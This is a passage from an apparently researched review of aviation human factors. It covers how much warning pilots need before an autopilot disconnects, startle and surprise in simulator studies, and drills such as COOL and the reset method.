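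Whether the pilots kept their hands on the column mattered more. Of the 13 who held it while the autopilot was flying, only two did not discover the ice until the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not hold it. Those who held the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose whether to hold it, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to do so. But holding the column plausibly helped them notice the ice, because its movement was the main clue and the simulated cockpit had no display for the fault. Pilots of some newer aircraft would lack this clue because their controls do not move with the autopilot.

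Pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. On autopilot, most of them saw the engine's pressure reading fall, perhaps because they had more attention for the instruments. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot near a storm therefore gains less than expected by flying by hand, and could miss something on the radar.

The FAA has a partial answer to hidden faults, which it calls "bark before bite". If the autopilot is holding the controls far to one side to compensate for something, such as more ice on one wing than the other, the aircraft may roll suddenly when it disconnects. The FAA wants an alert early enough for the crew to put their hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. This is the nearest thing in the guidance to an advance warning of a handover, and it suits storms well, but the FAA doesn't specify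 how many seconds of warning the crew should get. The alert also doesn't cover every automatic disconnection. On Air France 447, the autopilot lost its airspeed data while the aircraft was in trim, so there was no imbalance to warn the crew about.

The FAA does not require flight tests of autopilots in severe turbulence or severe windshear, because such tests would be too dangerous. It relies on simulator tests for those conditions.

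### The assumptions behind the 737 MAX

Too many alerts can also slow a pilot's response. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one in the Java Sea in October 2018 and the other near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS, an automatic function that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked while the pilots were flying by hand, so it was not part of the autopilot. But Boeing had similarly assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly in time.

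According to the American aviation magazine Flying, Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it expected them to treat a malfunction as runaway trim, a fault they already knew. In the accidents, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), as quoted in Aerospace America, that the alerts together "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the right procedure. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of the alerts at once.

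Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the assumptions used to certify the 737 Max did not match what the crews had faced, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but did not clearly explain how to account for several simultaneous alerts. One of its seven recommendations was that manufacturers consider how every possible alert and indication affects the way pilots recognise a fault and respond.

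Twenty-one years before the first crash, FAA researchers found that more than half of a group of trained pilots could not cope with runaway nose-down trim. The light aircraft in the study differed from an airliner in many ways, so the study could not have predicted the accidents. But it gave a reason to check whether pilots would recognise runaway trim quickly and stop it.

The MAX accidents also show that giving pilots more time to react would be only part of the remedy. If several alarms point to different problems, the pilot may spend the extra seconds on the wrong one. A faulty sensor or a storm can easily set off such a mix of alarms, as happened on Air France 447, when the crew received many messages.

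### The time a pilot has and the time a pilot needs

Helicopter engineers judge more directly whether a warning is early enough. After a helicopter's engines fail, its rotor slows within seconds. The pilot must usually lower the collective lever, which reduces the angle of all the blades, so that air rising through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent. If the rotor slows too much before the pilot does this, the pilot cannot recover.

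*Enhanced Warning and Intervention Strategies for the Protection of Rotor Speed* (Haddon and Hughes, 1995), a Westland Helicopters study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, compares two intervals that both start at the failure. The "available intervention time" ends when the rotor can no longer be saved. The "actual intervention time" ends when the pilot responds. It includes the time before any cue reaches the pilot, the time to decide and the time to move the controls. The design is safe only if the actual time never exceeds the available time.

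Modern helicopters tended to have lighter rotors that slowed faster, which left the pilot less time to respond. Heavier rotors would have reduced the aircraft's performance, and operators would not have accepted them, so the engineers looked for ways to shorten the pilot's response time. One of the best was a filter that predicted the fall in rotor speed and gave the warning 0.5 to 1.4 seconds earlier. They also proposed a system that would lower the lever automatically, although it would have to be extremely reliable.

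Seconds like these may matter a great deal. Between 1976 and July 1993, UK helicopters had 87 reportable accidents involving problems with rotor speed, ten of them fatal. Haddon and Hughes estimated that better protection could have prevented 82% of the accidents to which rotor speed contributed, or made them less severe. They and a test pilot had to judge from accident reports what each pilot would have done with a better system.

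The same comparison works for airliners. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw, in *Response Timing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center about low-airspeed alerts, add up the delays that an alert has to cover:

total time needed = time to generate the alert + time for the crew to act + time for equipment to respond + time for the aircraft to recover.

Some of these delays overlap, so adding them up may overstate the total. But the last two can be long. One propulsion expert told the researchers that a large engine could take more than 30 seconds to reach full power. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit the seawall at San Francisco in July 2013, the low-airspeed alert came about 11 seconds before impact, which the NTSB considered too late to be effective.

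Haworth and colleagues also argue that regulators should question fixed delay values, because some may date from aircraft that pilots mostly flew by hand. They would measure real crews and design for the 95th percentile, a time that only the slowest 5% exceed. A limit based on the average would be too short for roughly half of all crews. In the FAA study's moderate roll, the pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once needed 5.9 seconds on average, but a limit that covered nine in ten of them would have to be about nine seconds.

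### Windshear warnings near the ground

Windshear is a sharp change in the wind over a short distance. Its most dangerous form near a storm is a microburst, a small, powerful downdraught that spreads out when it hits the ground. An aircraft that flies into one first meets a headwind, which raises its airspeed, then sinking air, and finally a tailwind, which lowers its airspeed. If a 20-knot headwind becomes a 20-knot tailwind within a few seconds, the aircraft loses almost 40 knots of airspeed with little height in which to recover.

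A reactive windshear system detects windshear only once the aircraft is in it, so it gives no warning time in the sense used here. EASA classes its alert as a time-critical warning. Such an alert needs its own voice message or tone and its own signal directly in front of each pilot, so that the crew knows what is happening without looking at any other display.

A predictive system uses the aircraft's weather radar to measure how fast raindrops ahead are moving towards or away from the aircraft, and raises the alarm when the pattern resembles a microburst. NASA, which tested such sensors in flight in the early 1990s, aimed for a warning of roughly 10 to 40 seconds. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers 0.4 to 1.6 nautical miles in that time. A much earlier alert would be less reliable, because a microburst can form and fade within minutes.

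Ten to 40 seconds can be enough here because the crew has little to decide, though it would not be enough for the detour around a storm cell described earlier. After a predictive warning on approach, the pilots abandon the landing and climb away. If the aircraft is already in the windshear, they apply maximum thrust, raise the nose to a set angle or follow the flight director, and leave the flaps and landing gear as they are until they are clear. They have practised this in the simulator, and the pilot flying an approach is likely to have a hand on or near the controls already.

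Suppose a crew gets 25 seconds' warning, takes five to react and waits another eight for the engines to reach full thrust. That leaves 12 seconds to climb before the wind changes. At 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft gains 400 feet, plus any speed the crew has built up. If the engines needed 30 seconds to reach full thrust, the aircraft would enter the microburst before they got there, even if the pilots reacted instantly.

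A windshear warning comes with a pitch and a thrust setting, much like the message that might have helped the crew of Air France 447. This approach depends on one response being right nearly every time. A crew that meets a storm cell in cruise has to choose which way to turn and check what lies behind the cell, and no single drill covers that. Surprise can delay or disrupt even the windshear drill, though the pilot has practised it many times.

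## Simulator tests of expected and unexpected emergencies

Pilots usually practise emergencies knowing roughly what is about to happen, which in effect gives them a warning. Researchers can measure how much this warning helps by giving pilots the same emergency twice in a simulator, once when they expect it and once when they don't.

In 2013, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. They gave the pilots emergencies from their regular training in a realistic 747 simulator. According to a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before.

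The pilots clearly knew the procedures. According to Geven, they lacked practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms, because predictable drills don't require it. However, Casner and his colleagues changed both how the emergencies looked and whether the pilots expected them, so we can't tell from their results how much of the trouble came from the lack of notice.

### The same stall with and without notice

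Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same. They tested 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, in Desdemona, a Dutch simulator that can rotate around three axes. Its cockpit resembled a Boeing 737's, and its software simulated how an airliner behaves after it stalls. Each pilot had a 20-minute briefing on stall recovery and then practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls.

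The test stall began with a sudden tailwind that took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots noticing. Before the expected stall, the pilots had about three minutes' warning. During that time they flew straight and level by hand, knowing that something would stall the aircraft when they crossed a river.

Before the surprise stall, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and that they were about to judge how realistic some illusions felt. They were to start climbing over an airfield and pay attention to their sense of pitch. About five seconds before they reached the airfield, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttle levers. The stall began while they were looking away from their instruments. Half the pilots flew the surprise stall first, and the other half flew the expected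 one first.

On average, pilots made their first control input 2.0 seconds after the tailwind began when they expected the stall, and 4.1 seconds after when they didn't. In both cases, they then needed about 22 seconds to stop the descent. The whole event lasted 24.9 seconds from the start of the tailwind when they expected the stall, and 26.0 seconds when they didn't. Surprise therefore roughly doubled the takeover time but prolonged the event by only about a second. Pilots lost 1,508 feet of altitude when they expected the stall, and about 185 feet more when they didn't.

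Surprise had a larger effect on what the pilots did. The researchers checked four steps of the recovery that the pilots had just practised.

| Step | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before steering hard | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push promptly and avoid another stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
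| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots completed an average of 2.3 of the four steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't, and no pilot did better when surprised. Notice had a large effect on whether pilots lowered the nose first (d = 1.23, where 0.8 counts as large) and medium to large effects on the other three steps. One pilot completed all four steps when he expected the stall. When it surprised him, he did nothing for about six seconds, then pushed the nose fully down while steering as hard as he could against the bank. Another pulled the nose up too early and too hard as the airspeed returned, which set off the stall warning again.

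Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. Landman and colleagues caution that the sickness question probably affected the timings, since a pilot who is looking at the throttle levers will react late whether or not the stall is a surprise. The distraction explains less well why so many pilots did the steps in the wrong order once they had started. Advance notice also didn't make up for limited practice, since half of the pilots who had three minutes' warning and a fresh rehearsal still pushed too late or too little, or set off another stall warning. The researchers could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would be less affected by surprise.

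### Replacing a wrong explanation

Landman and colleagues attribute these results to reframing, the effortful switch from one explanation to another. Pilots who were waiting for an illusion could easily have taken a strange sensation that the nose was rising as part of the exercise. Before they could recall the recovery steps, they had to notice that the airspeed and the shaking control column did not fit an illusion, drop that idea, think of a stall and check it against the instruments. Pilots who expected the stall had done this thinking before it began. One participant said afterwards that he'd had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

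Stress slows this switch because the pilot has to hold the old explanation, the evidence against it and a possible replacement in working memory, and stress reduces its capacity. A stressed pilot may stay confused or adopt a new explanation that is also wrong. Meanwhile the aircraft may become harder to control, which adds to the stress. Landman, Groen and colleagues write in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can make pilots respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation.

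The stall experiment supports the part of the model about surprise better than the part about stress. Pilots rated their anxiety at 4.1 out of 10 in the surprise stall and 3.3 in the expected one, a difference that could be due to chance. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both. The pilots performed worse when surprised even though they were about equally stressed, but the experiment can't show how much slower they would have been in a frightening situation. Landman and colleagues suspect that the stress of a real upset would make pilots perform considerably worse.

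If the model is right, a warning helps most when it gives the pilot the correct explanation. If these pilots had heard a chime three minutes before the stall, they would have known that something was coming, but they might have spent the time preparing for an illusion instead of a stall.

### A fire bell at 240 feet

*The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events* describes a June 2012 experiment in which Martin, Murray and Bates tested how a startling noise affects a manoeuvre that pilots know well. Eighteen pilots qualified on the aircraft type each flew two instrument approaches by hand in an airline jet simulator. The simulated aircraft was probably a Boeing 737, the type named in a later article on their startle research, *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*.

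The cloud reached down to 100 feet above the ground. At 200 feet, the decision altitude, a pilot who can't see the runway has to abandon the approach and climb away. On the first approach, a cargo fire bell and a loud bang sounded at 240 feet, which at a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute was about three and a half seconds before the decision altitude. The second approach had neither.

An aircraft sinks a little further after the pilot decides to climb. The pilots' lowest point averaged 166 feet without the noise, leaving out one go-around that the pilot himself called lazy, and 130 feet with it. The average difference of 36 feet corresponds to about three seconds of descent, but few pilots were close to it. The median pilot sank only 20 feet lower after the noise, or less than two seconds of descent.

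Five of the 18 pilots performed normally after the noise and six were slightly late. The other seven did much worse. Three sank to 86, 66 and 56 feet before climbing away, two landed, and two hastily began to climb before reaching the decision altitude. The pilot who sank to 56 feet was roughly nine seconds late, assuming the typical descent rate. Fourteen pilots noticed a physical reaction such as a racing heart, and eleven said they had been confused or indecisive for a while.

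The experiment has some weaknesses. All the pilots flew the noisy approach first, so they had already practised the go-around when they flew the quiet one. Martin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.005, but the average and spread they report give about 0.03, which is weaker evidence. And a pilot who believes the cargo is on fire has a reason to land quickly. But in *Pathological Reactions* (2013), a magazine article about their research, Martin and colleagues write that both landings followed severely unstable approaches, which suggests that they were not calm decisions.

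The fire bell resembles a warning about the wrong problem, given a few seconds before the pilot has to act. The pilots already knew what to do at 200 feet, and the bell had no bearing on it. An alert that late can be worse than none if it startles or distracts the pilot.

### Startle and surprise in eight flights

A fire bell both startles and surprises, so Martin's results can't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues designed their eight flights to vary in startle and surprise. Their 26 pilots flew alone in a simulated Piper Seneca near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport while doing the number task described earlier. The researchers sometimes ran the task when nothing was about to happen, so that it wouldn't warn pilots of the next event.

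The table shows the pilots' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The last two columns compare their performance on the number task with their performance on the ground.

| Event | Startle | Surprise | Slower by | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 seconds | 2 points |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 seconds | 2 points |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 seconds | 5 points |
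| Main flight display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 seconds | 2 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 seconds | 10 points |
| One flap fails to extend | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 seconds | 13 points |
| Cargo slides towards the tail | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 seconds | 13 points |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 seconds | 30 points |

The black display surprised the pilots but hardly slowed them. They had a backup display and could see outside, so they could carry on without first working out why it had failed. The longest delays came in the three flights in which pilots had to correct the aircraft by hand. The false stall alarm also slowed responses considerably, even though it required no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the continuing noise may have been responsible. The pilots of Air France 447 also had to think while a stall warning sounded continuously.

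Before the lightning flight, the pilots received a weather report that mentioned thunderstorms. They still rated the strike fairly surprising and found it the most startling of the eight events. No group flew without this general warning, so how much it helped is unknown.

Surprise had no separate effect on response times within the same kind of flight, but the flights that surprised pilots most also tended to have slower responses (a correlation of 0.72). This correlation is based on only eight flights, and the more surprising ones were usually more startling too. In the doctoral dissertation *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, which includes the same experiment, Chen (2025) adds that nobody has yet shown that the surprise questionnaire predicts performance.

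These results don't necessarily conflict with the stall experiment. Chen's number task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, while Landman and colleagues checked whether pilots chose the right actions. A surprised pilot could respond promptly to the numbers and still misdiagnose the emergency.

Talone, Rivera and colleagues (2015) doubt that startle matters much by itself. For *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, they searched twenty years of American airline and commuter incident and accident reports and found 185 that mentioned startle, 1,762 that mentioned surprise and 2,826 that mentioned distraction, counting variants of each word. They believe that a startle reaction very rarely endangers a flight directly, and that events such as bird strikes do harm mainly by surprising and distracting the crew. Most of the reports were voluntary, so the counts are only suggestive.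 If they are right, making an alarm clearer would help more than making it gentler.

### Where the 30-second figure comes from

Articles on pilot training often say that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. Jackman (2017), in *Training for Startle*, reports the figure from a talk by Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, who took it from other people's research. In *Pathological Reactions*, Martin and colleagues apply the figure to hand and foot movements as well as thinking. They cite four papers published between 1959 and 1983, none of which tested people flying an aircraft.

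Thackray (1988), in *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, reviewed those experiments. Vlasak (1969) had people subtract numbers continuously in their heads and found that they did worse during the first 30 seconds after a startling stimulus. Woodhead (1959 and 1969) had people match symbols and found that they did worse for 17 to 31 seconds after a loud noise. The 30-second figure appears to come mainly from these two researchers.

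People regained control of their movements sooner. In Vlasak's line-tracing task, the disturbance lasted two or three seconds. In *Recovery of motor performance following startle*, Thackray and Touchstone (1969) startled 30 people with a 115-decibel noise during a tracking task, and their tracking was back to normal within 15 seconds. Landman's thesis cites Thackray's tracking research for the claim that manual skill suffers for 30 seconds or more, but this result does not support that claim.

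*Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) describes a test of 30 university students who were watching a simulated radar screen. After an hour the radar failed, and the students had to turn to a panel and press keys that matched the numbers on a display. The signal to begin was a 104-decibel burst of noise for half of them and a quiet burst for the rest.

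Both groups took just under three seconds on average to press the first key, and both were slower than normal for only about six seconds. The startled students made more mistakes in the first minute, an average of 3.1, compared with 1.9 in the other group. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that startle may impair thinking for about 30 to 60 seconds. But they counted the mistakes over the whole minute, so the extra mistakes could all have come in the first few seconds.

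Thirty seconds is therefore a plausible upper limit on how long a loud noise disrupts demanding mental work in a laboratory, but nobody in these experiments measured it as a recovery time for pilots. It also covers only what Thackray calls the "shock phase" of an emergency. After that, a pilot may need much longer to work out what is wrong, as the 737 crew near Brisbane did. In Chen's experiment, all three events that required manual correction were still affecting pilots when the measurements ended.

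Individuals also differed widely from the average. On video, some of the startled students looked dazed while others began the new task almost at once. In an experiment by Sternbach that Thackray describes, people had to press a button when they heard a pistol shot. The fastest took 0.13 seconds and the slowest 3.26 seconds. One of the slow responders said he had known he was supposed to do something but couldn't think what. An alert that gives the average pilot enough time could give too little to a pilot who reacts this slowly.

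The uncertainty over how long a badly startled pilot needs to recover matters most for warnings of between about 10 seconds and a minute, such as the windshear alerts described earlier. A five-minute warning leaves the pilot at least four minutes whether recovery takes 10 seconds or 60. A five-second warning is too short for recovery under any of these estimates.

### What these experiments leave open about warning time

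None of these four experiments varied the warning time before an autopilot disconnection, so they provide only indirect evidence on the benefit of having several minutes of warning rather than a few seconds.

The expected stall is the closest match to a long warning. The pilots knew what would happen, where, and what to do about it, and they had just practised the recovery. Their improvement over the surprise stall is therefore probably close to the most that mental preparation alone could achieve for pilots with that much training. Five seconds' notice of the same stall might have given them most of this benefit or very little of it. A pilot can hear "stall coming, nose down" in about two seconds, but might still be deciding whether to believe it when the stall begins.

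How much a warning helps also depends on how complicated the response is. Thackray mentions a study in which secretaries had to press a button near their typewriters whenever a buzzer sounded, which happened once or twice a week. In the first month they took 0.8 seconds, only about a third longer than when they knew the buzzer was coming. In the stall experiment, surprise doubled the response time and disrupted the steps that followed. A warning presumably helps more when the pilot has to choose among several responses, as a crew near a storm cell often does.

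In some ways, the experiments understate the harm surprise would do on an airline flight. People in a simulator know that they are safe and that something will probably go wrong. The pilots in the Landman, Martin and Chen experiments were also already flying by hand. A pilot who has been supervising an autopilot for hours has to take hold of the controls and find out what the aircraft is doing, and these experiments did not measure how long that takes. On the other hand, the sickness question in the stall experiment made the surprise condition harder than a lack of warning alone would have.

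The expected stall also differed from a storm warning because the pilots could not prevent the stall. They had three minutes to think but no reason to change course, call another pilot or look up a pitch and thrust setting. A real crew with five minutes' warning could do all of this, but the comparison between expected and surprise stalls does not measure any benefit from doing so.

To measure the effect of warning time directly, researchers would have to disconnect the autopilot with no notice, five seconds' notice or five minutes' notice. They would also have to vary the alert, giving some pilots only a tone and telling others what is wrong and what to do first. Crews with five minutes' notice might steer around the storm and never face the conditions the other crews had to handle, so researchers would need to record how many crews avoided the storm as well as how well the rest recovered.

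## Whether training or a drill shortens recovery from surprise

Some evidence suggests that a pilot's preparation matters more than the length of warning. The thirteen Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings kept control without any warning, while half of the pilots in the stall experiment mishandled the push on the controls even with three minutes' notice. On this view, an unprepared pilot may waste five minutes of warning, while a well-prepared one needs only seconds because they already have a frame that fits the event.

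Airlines can prepare pilots by varying the emergencies they practise or by teaching them a drill to use after any surprise. The main experiments on both methods mostly measured what pilots did and seldom measured how long they took to recover. None also varied the length of the warning, so they don't directly show whether preparation or a longer warning helps more.

### Practice with unknown failures

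In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, published a test of varied training with 20 airline pilots. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft, and an engine or the rudder failed in every run. The researchers told ten pilots what would fail and how to respond, and had them repeat each kind of failure several times before moving on. They told the other ten only that something would go wrong. For this group, they mixed up the failures, varied the timing, the wind and the side affected, and explained the failure after the first run of each pair. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

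The pilots then flew a circuit at a different airport. The right engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, a combination that neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control. At low speed, uneven thrust can roll this aircraft harder than the controls can correct, so a pilot has to land with little throttle or keep the speed up. When the speed fell to the critical 80 knots, pilots with varied practice averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, and the others averaged 56%.

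Varied practice didn't clearly help pilots identify the faults faster. Pilots with varied practice took 22 seconds on average to identify the engine failure, compared with 20.5 seconds for the others. The varied-practice group identified the rudder failure sooner, after 11 seconds instead of 24, but only 12 of the 20 pilots identified it correctly, and the difference could be due to chance.

Varied practice also made no clear difference in a test of a failure that neither group had practised, in which the displayed airspeed drifted away from the true airspeed by one knot every second. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that again could be due to chance. A crew could spend two of its five minutes identifying a fault this gradual. However, the pilots had practised for only half an hour, and longer training might do more.

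### Four callouts for the first minute

Michael Gillen, the United Airlines captain whose talk was the source of Jackman's 30-second figure, trained pilots in what to do first after any startling event. He summed up the approach as "live for the next 60 seconds". *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) tested 40 two-pilot airline crews in full flight simulators. About half of the crews first had roughly an hour of briefing and simulator practice. An article on his work (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) lists the callouts they learned: pitch to the horizon, power to 80%, level the wings, then analyse what is wrong.

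Twenty crews flew a scenario much like Air France 447. They were cruising at 35,000 feet and steering around storms when their airspeed system iced over and the autopilot disconnected. An engine fire warning then added to the confusion. The other 20 crews got a landing gear warning on approach, when they were already short of fuel.

Gillen graded each crew from 1 to 5, using criteria from an airline's FAA-approved training programme. A 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline transport pilot. In the high-altitude scenario, a crew scored 3 if it had some difficulty diagnosing the problem but stayed within 10 degrees in pitch and roll and 100 feet in altitude. It scored 2 if it was confused or misdiagnosed the problem and deviated by more than 20 degrees or 200 feet. It scored 4 if it diagnosed the problem correctly and stayed within 5 degrees and 50 feet. In the low-altitude scenario, a crew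 scored 3 if it landed safely with at least 30 minutes of fuel left.

| Scenario | Untrained crews | Trained crews |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.73 (11 crews) |
| Low altitude | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) |

The trained crews scored about one point higher, roughly the difference between a confused crew and one that meets the standard. But Gillen graded the crews himself and probably knew which ones had taken the training. The untrained crews had no extra hour in the simulator, so some of the gain may come from practice of any kind. He tested each crew only once, right after its regular training. All 40 crews eventually recovered, but he did not report how long they took.

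Still, the callouts give pilots a target pitch, which the pilot flying on Air France 447 lacked. With its nose on the horizon instead of 2.5 degrees above it, that aircraft would have descended at roughly 2,000 feet a minute. That rate is fairly safe at 35,000 feet but not near the ground.

### The drill that NLR and KLM developed

A pilot can also learn a drill for dealing with the surprise itself. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) developed one with the airline KLM for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and described it in *Startle Effect Management* (2018). KLM pilots already used the words "unload, roll, power" for recovering an aircraft from an extreme attitude, and the developers reused them for what they called a "mental upset".

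To "unload", pilots push their backs into their seats, which makes them less likely to fixate on one instrument. They breathe in deeply through the nose and out more slowly through the mouth. Then they tense their thigh muscles and relax their arms and shoulders. Finally, each pilot asks the other by name how they are doing and listens to the answer. If the colleague doesn't respond, a light push on the shoulder may help.

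To "roll", one pilot says aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it, and the other corrects or adds to the list. They decide what is happening only after this. In the "power" step, which is about the decision, the crew thinks ahead to coming threats and checks for missing information, contradictions and wrong assumptions.

Pilots have to postpone the drill when the flight path is not under control or when someone's safety is at immediate risk, as in an explosive decompression. They can use it once they have dealt with the danger.

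NLR and KLM taught the drill to 44 KLM pilots in about three hours, half in a classroom and half in a simulator. They had before-and-after results for 19 of the pilots. At the start, eight of the 19 called out their observations before interpreting them, and 16 did so at the end, which was the only significant improvement. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15. The emergency was different each time, and instructors stopped most scenarios before the crew had finished deciding what to do, so we can't tell from the trial whether the drill led to better decisions or a faster recovery.

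Pilots rated the training 8.3 out of 10, but they soon dropped parts of the drill. In the simulator, the share who used the breathing technique fell from 71% just after the classroom lesson to 50% by the end of the session. Of the 18 pilots who answered a questionnaire two months later, half had been startled or surprised in flight since the training, and only one had used the drill to control their emotions. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

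### Better decisions but worse immediate flying

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, compared 12 airline pilots who learned a similar drill with 12 who had the same simulator practice without it. The four items spell COOL:

- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
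- **Observe:** call out pitch, speed, bank, altitude and vertical speed, and anything unusual.
- **Outline:** say what makes sense and what doesn't, and name the likely problem.
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

The pilots flew alone in a simulated light aircraft through four emergencies, including a false stall alarm and cargo that slid towards the tail. The researchers counted how many of their criteria for good performance each pilot met.

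| What the criteria covered | With the drill | Without the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions, such as allowing more room to land | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The drill improved decisions but made the immediate flying worse. When the cargo slid back, the nose pitched up violently, and most pilots in both groups let it rise above 20 degrees. Of these, four of the ten with the drill brought it back below 20 degrees within ten seconds, compared with six of the eight without the drill. Recordings survive for eight of the ten with the drill, and five of those eight had started to call out their instruments before they recovered. One took a deep breath and calmly reported a pitch of over 30 degrees and a stall warning while the aircraft was still stalling.

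All of these pilots had agreed beforehand that flying came first, but an instruction to fly first was clearly not enough. They may have been keener to use the drill than they would be in service, because they knew they were there to test it and it was on a note attached to the control column.

The drill didn't speed up diagnosis either. When the airspeed reading drifted, half of each group reduced the throttle within two minutes, which the researchers took as a sign that the pilot had identified the problem. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved. The better decisions seem to have come from assessing the aircraft's condition, which can help even a pilot who never finds the cause.

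Some pilots found COOL too much work, so Piras, Landman and colleagues tested a shorter drill in *Easy as ABC* (2023) that puts flying first: Aviate, Breathe, Check. Pilots rated it more highly than COOL, but it had no significant effect on their performance. Shortening the drill may have removed COOL's benefit as well as the extra work.

### What pilots said about the reset method

A major European airline has used an adapted version of the NLR drill, the "reset method", since 2017. A pilot announces a reset, pushes back into the seat, breathes, tenses and relaxes the shoulders and arms, and checks on the other pilot. The crew then calls out its observations before drawing conclusions. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with ten of the airline's pilots.

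All ten pilots liked the method, and none had experienced harm from it. One crew noticed a warning light they had missed before the reset. One pilot asked a colleague how he was and learned that the colleague was badly startled and blamed himself for the event. Pilots often used only part of the method. They valued checking on a colleague most and rarely did the muscle exercise.

The main obstacle to doing a reset was the urge to act at once. One pilot said he had acted immediately and "forgot to think", while others felt that a reset would waste time. In what Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox", pilots need the method more as they become more stressed, but also find it harder to start. One pilot doubted that a reset was possible in turbulence so strong that nobody could read the instruments, and a crew could well meet such turbulence in a storm.

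Seven of the ten were instructors, who may think better of the method than their colleagues do, and people's memories of how surprised they were are unreliable. But concerns about time also came up outside this airline, in a survey of 234 helicopter pilots described in *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*. Of those pilots, 90% were open to using Aviate, Breathe, Check.

### How many seconds a drill takes

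None of these researchers reported how long their drill took, but Landman and colleagues published transcripts of two pilots using COOL. Each pilot used about 25 words to call out the observations, which takes about 10 seconds at 150 words a minute. Naming the problem and making a plan took 20 to about 100 words, or 8 to 40 seconds. The figures below for breathing and for checking on a colleague are rough guesses.

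| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| One slow breath, relaxing at the same time | 6–10 seconds |
| Asking the other pilot how they are and listening | 3–5 seconds |
| Calling out observations, by one pilot or both | 10–20 seconds |
| Naming the problem and making a plan | 8–40 seconds |
| Total | 27–75 seconds |

A crew needs about 9 to 15 seconds if they only take a breath and check on each other, but a pilot who has to diagnose a difficult problem may need minutes, with or without a drill.

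A five-second warning is too short for even one slow breath, and the pilot needs those seconds to take hold of the controls and find the right attitude. A rehearsed first action, such as Gillen's "pitch to the horizon", could help. Such preparation can make up for some of the missing time, as it does in a windshear escape, but a calming drill can't because it takes time itself.

With five minutes' warning, even the full drill takes no more than a quarter of the time, and the autopilot is still flying. But doing the drill before turning leaves less time to move aside. In the earlier example of an airliner approaching a storm cell at 480 knots, a crew that spends 75 seconds on the drill before turning ends up about 14 nautical miles to the side instead of 19. The 15-second version reduces that distance by only one mile. A crew that already knows which side is clear can avoid the delay by starting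 the turn first and doing the drill on the new heading.

When there is no warning, a crew can use the drill only if the aircraft stays stable long enough. Air France 447 might have stayed stable for about 50 seconds if the pilot flying had held the nose steady and the wings level. The pilot monitoring could have used that time to take a breath, check on the pilot flying, and call out the pitch and altitude. Once the aircraft was climbing fast, the crew had to lower the nose before attempting any drill.

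## Driving experiments that vary the length of the warning

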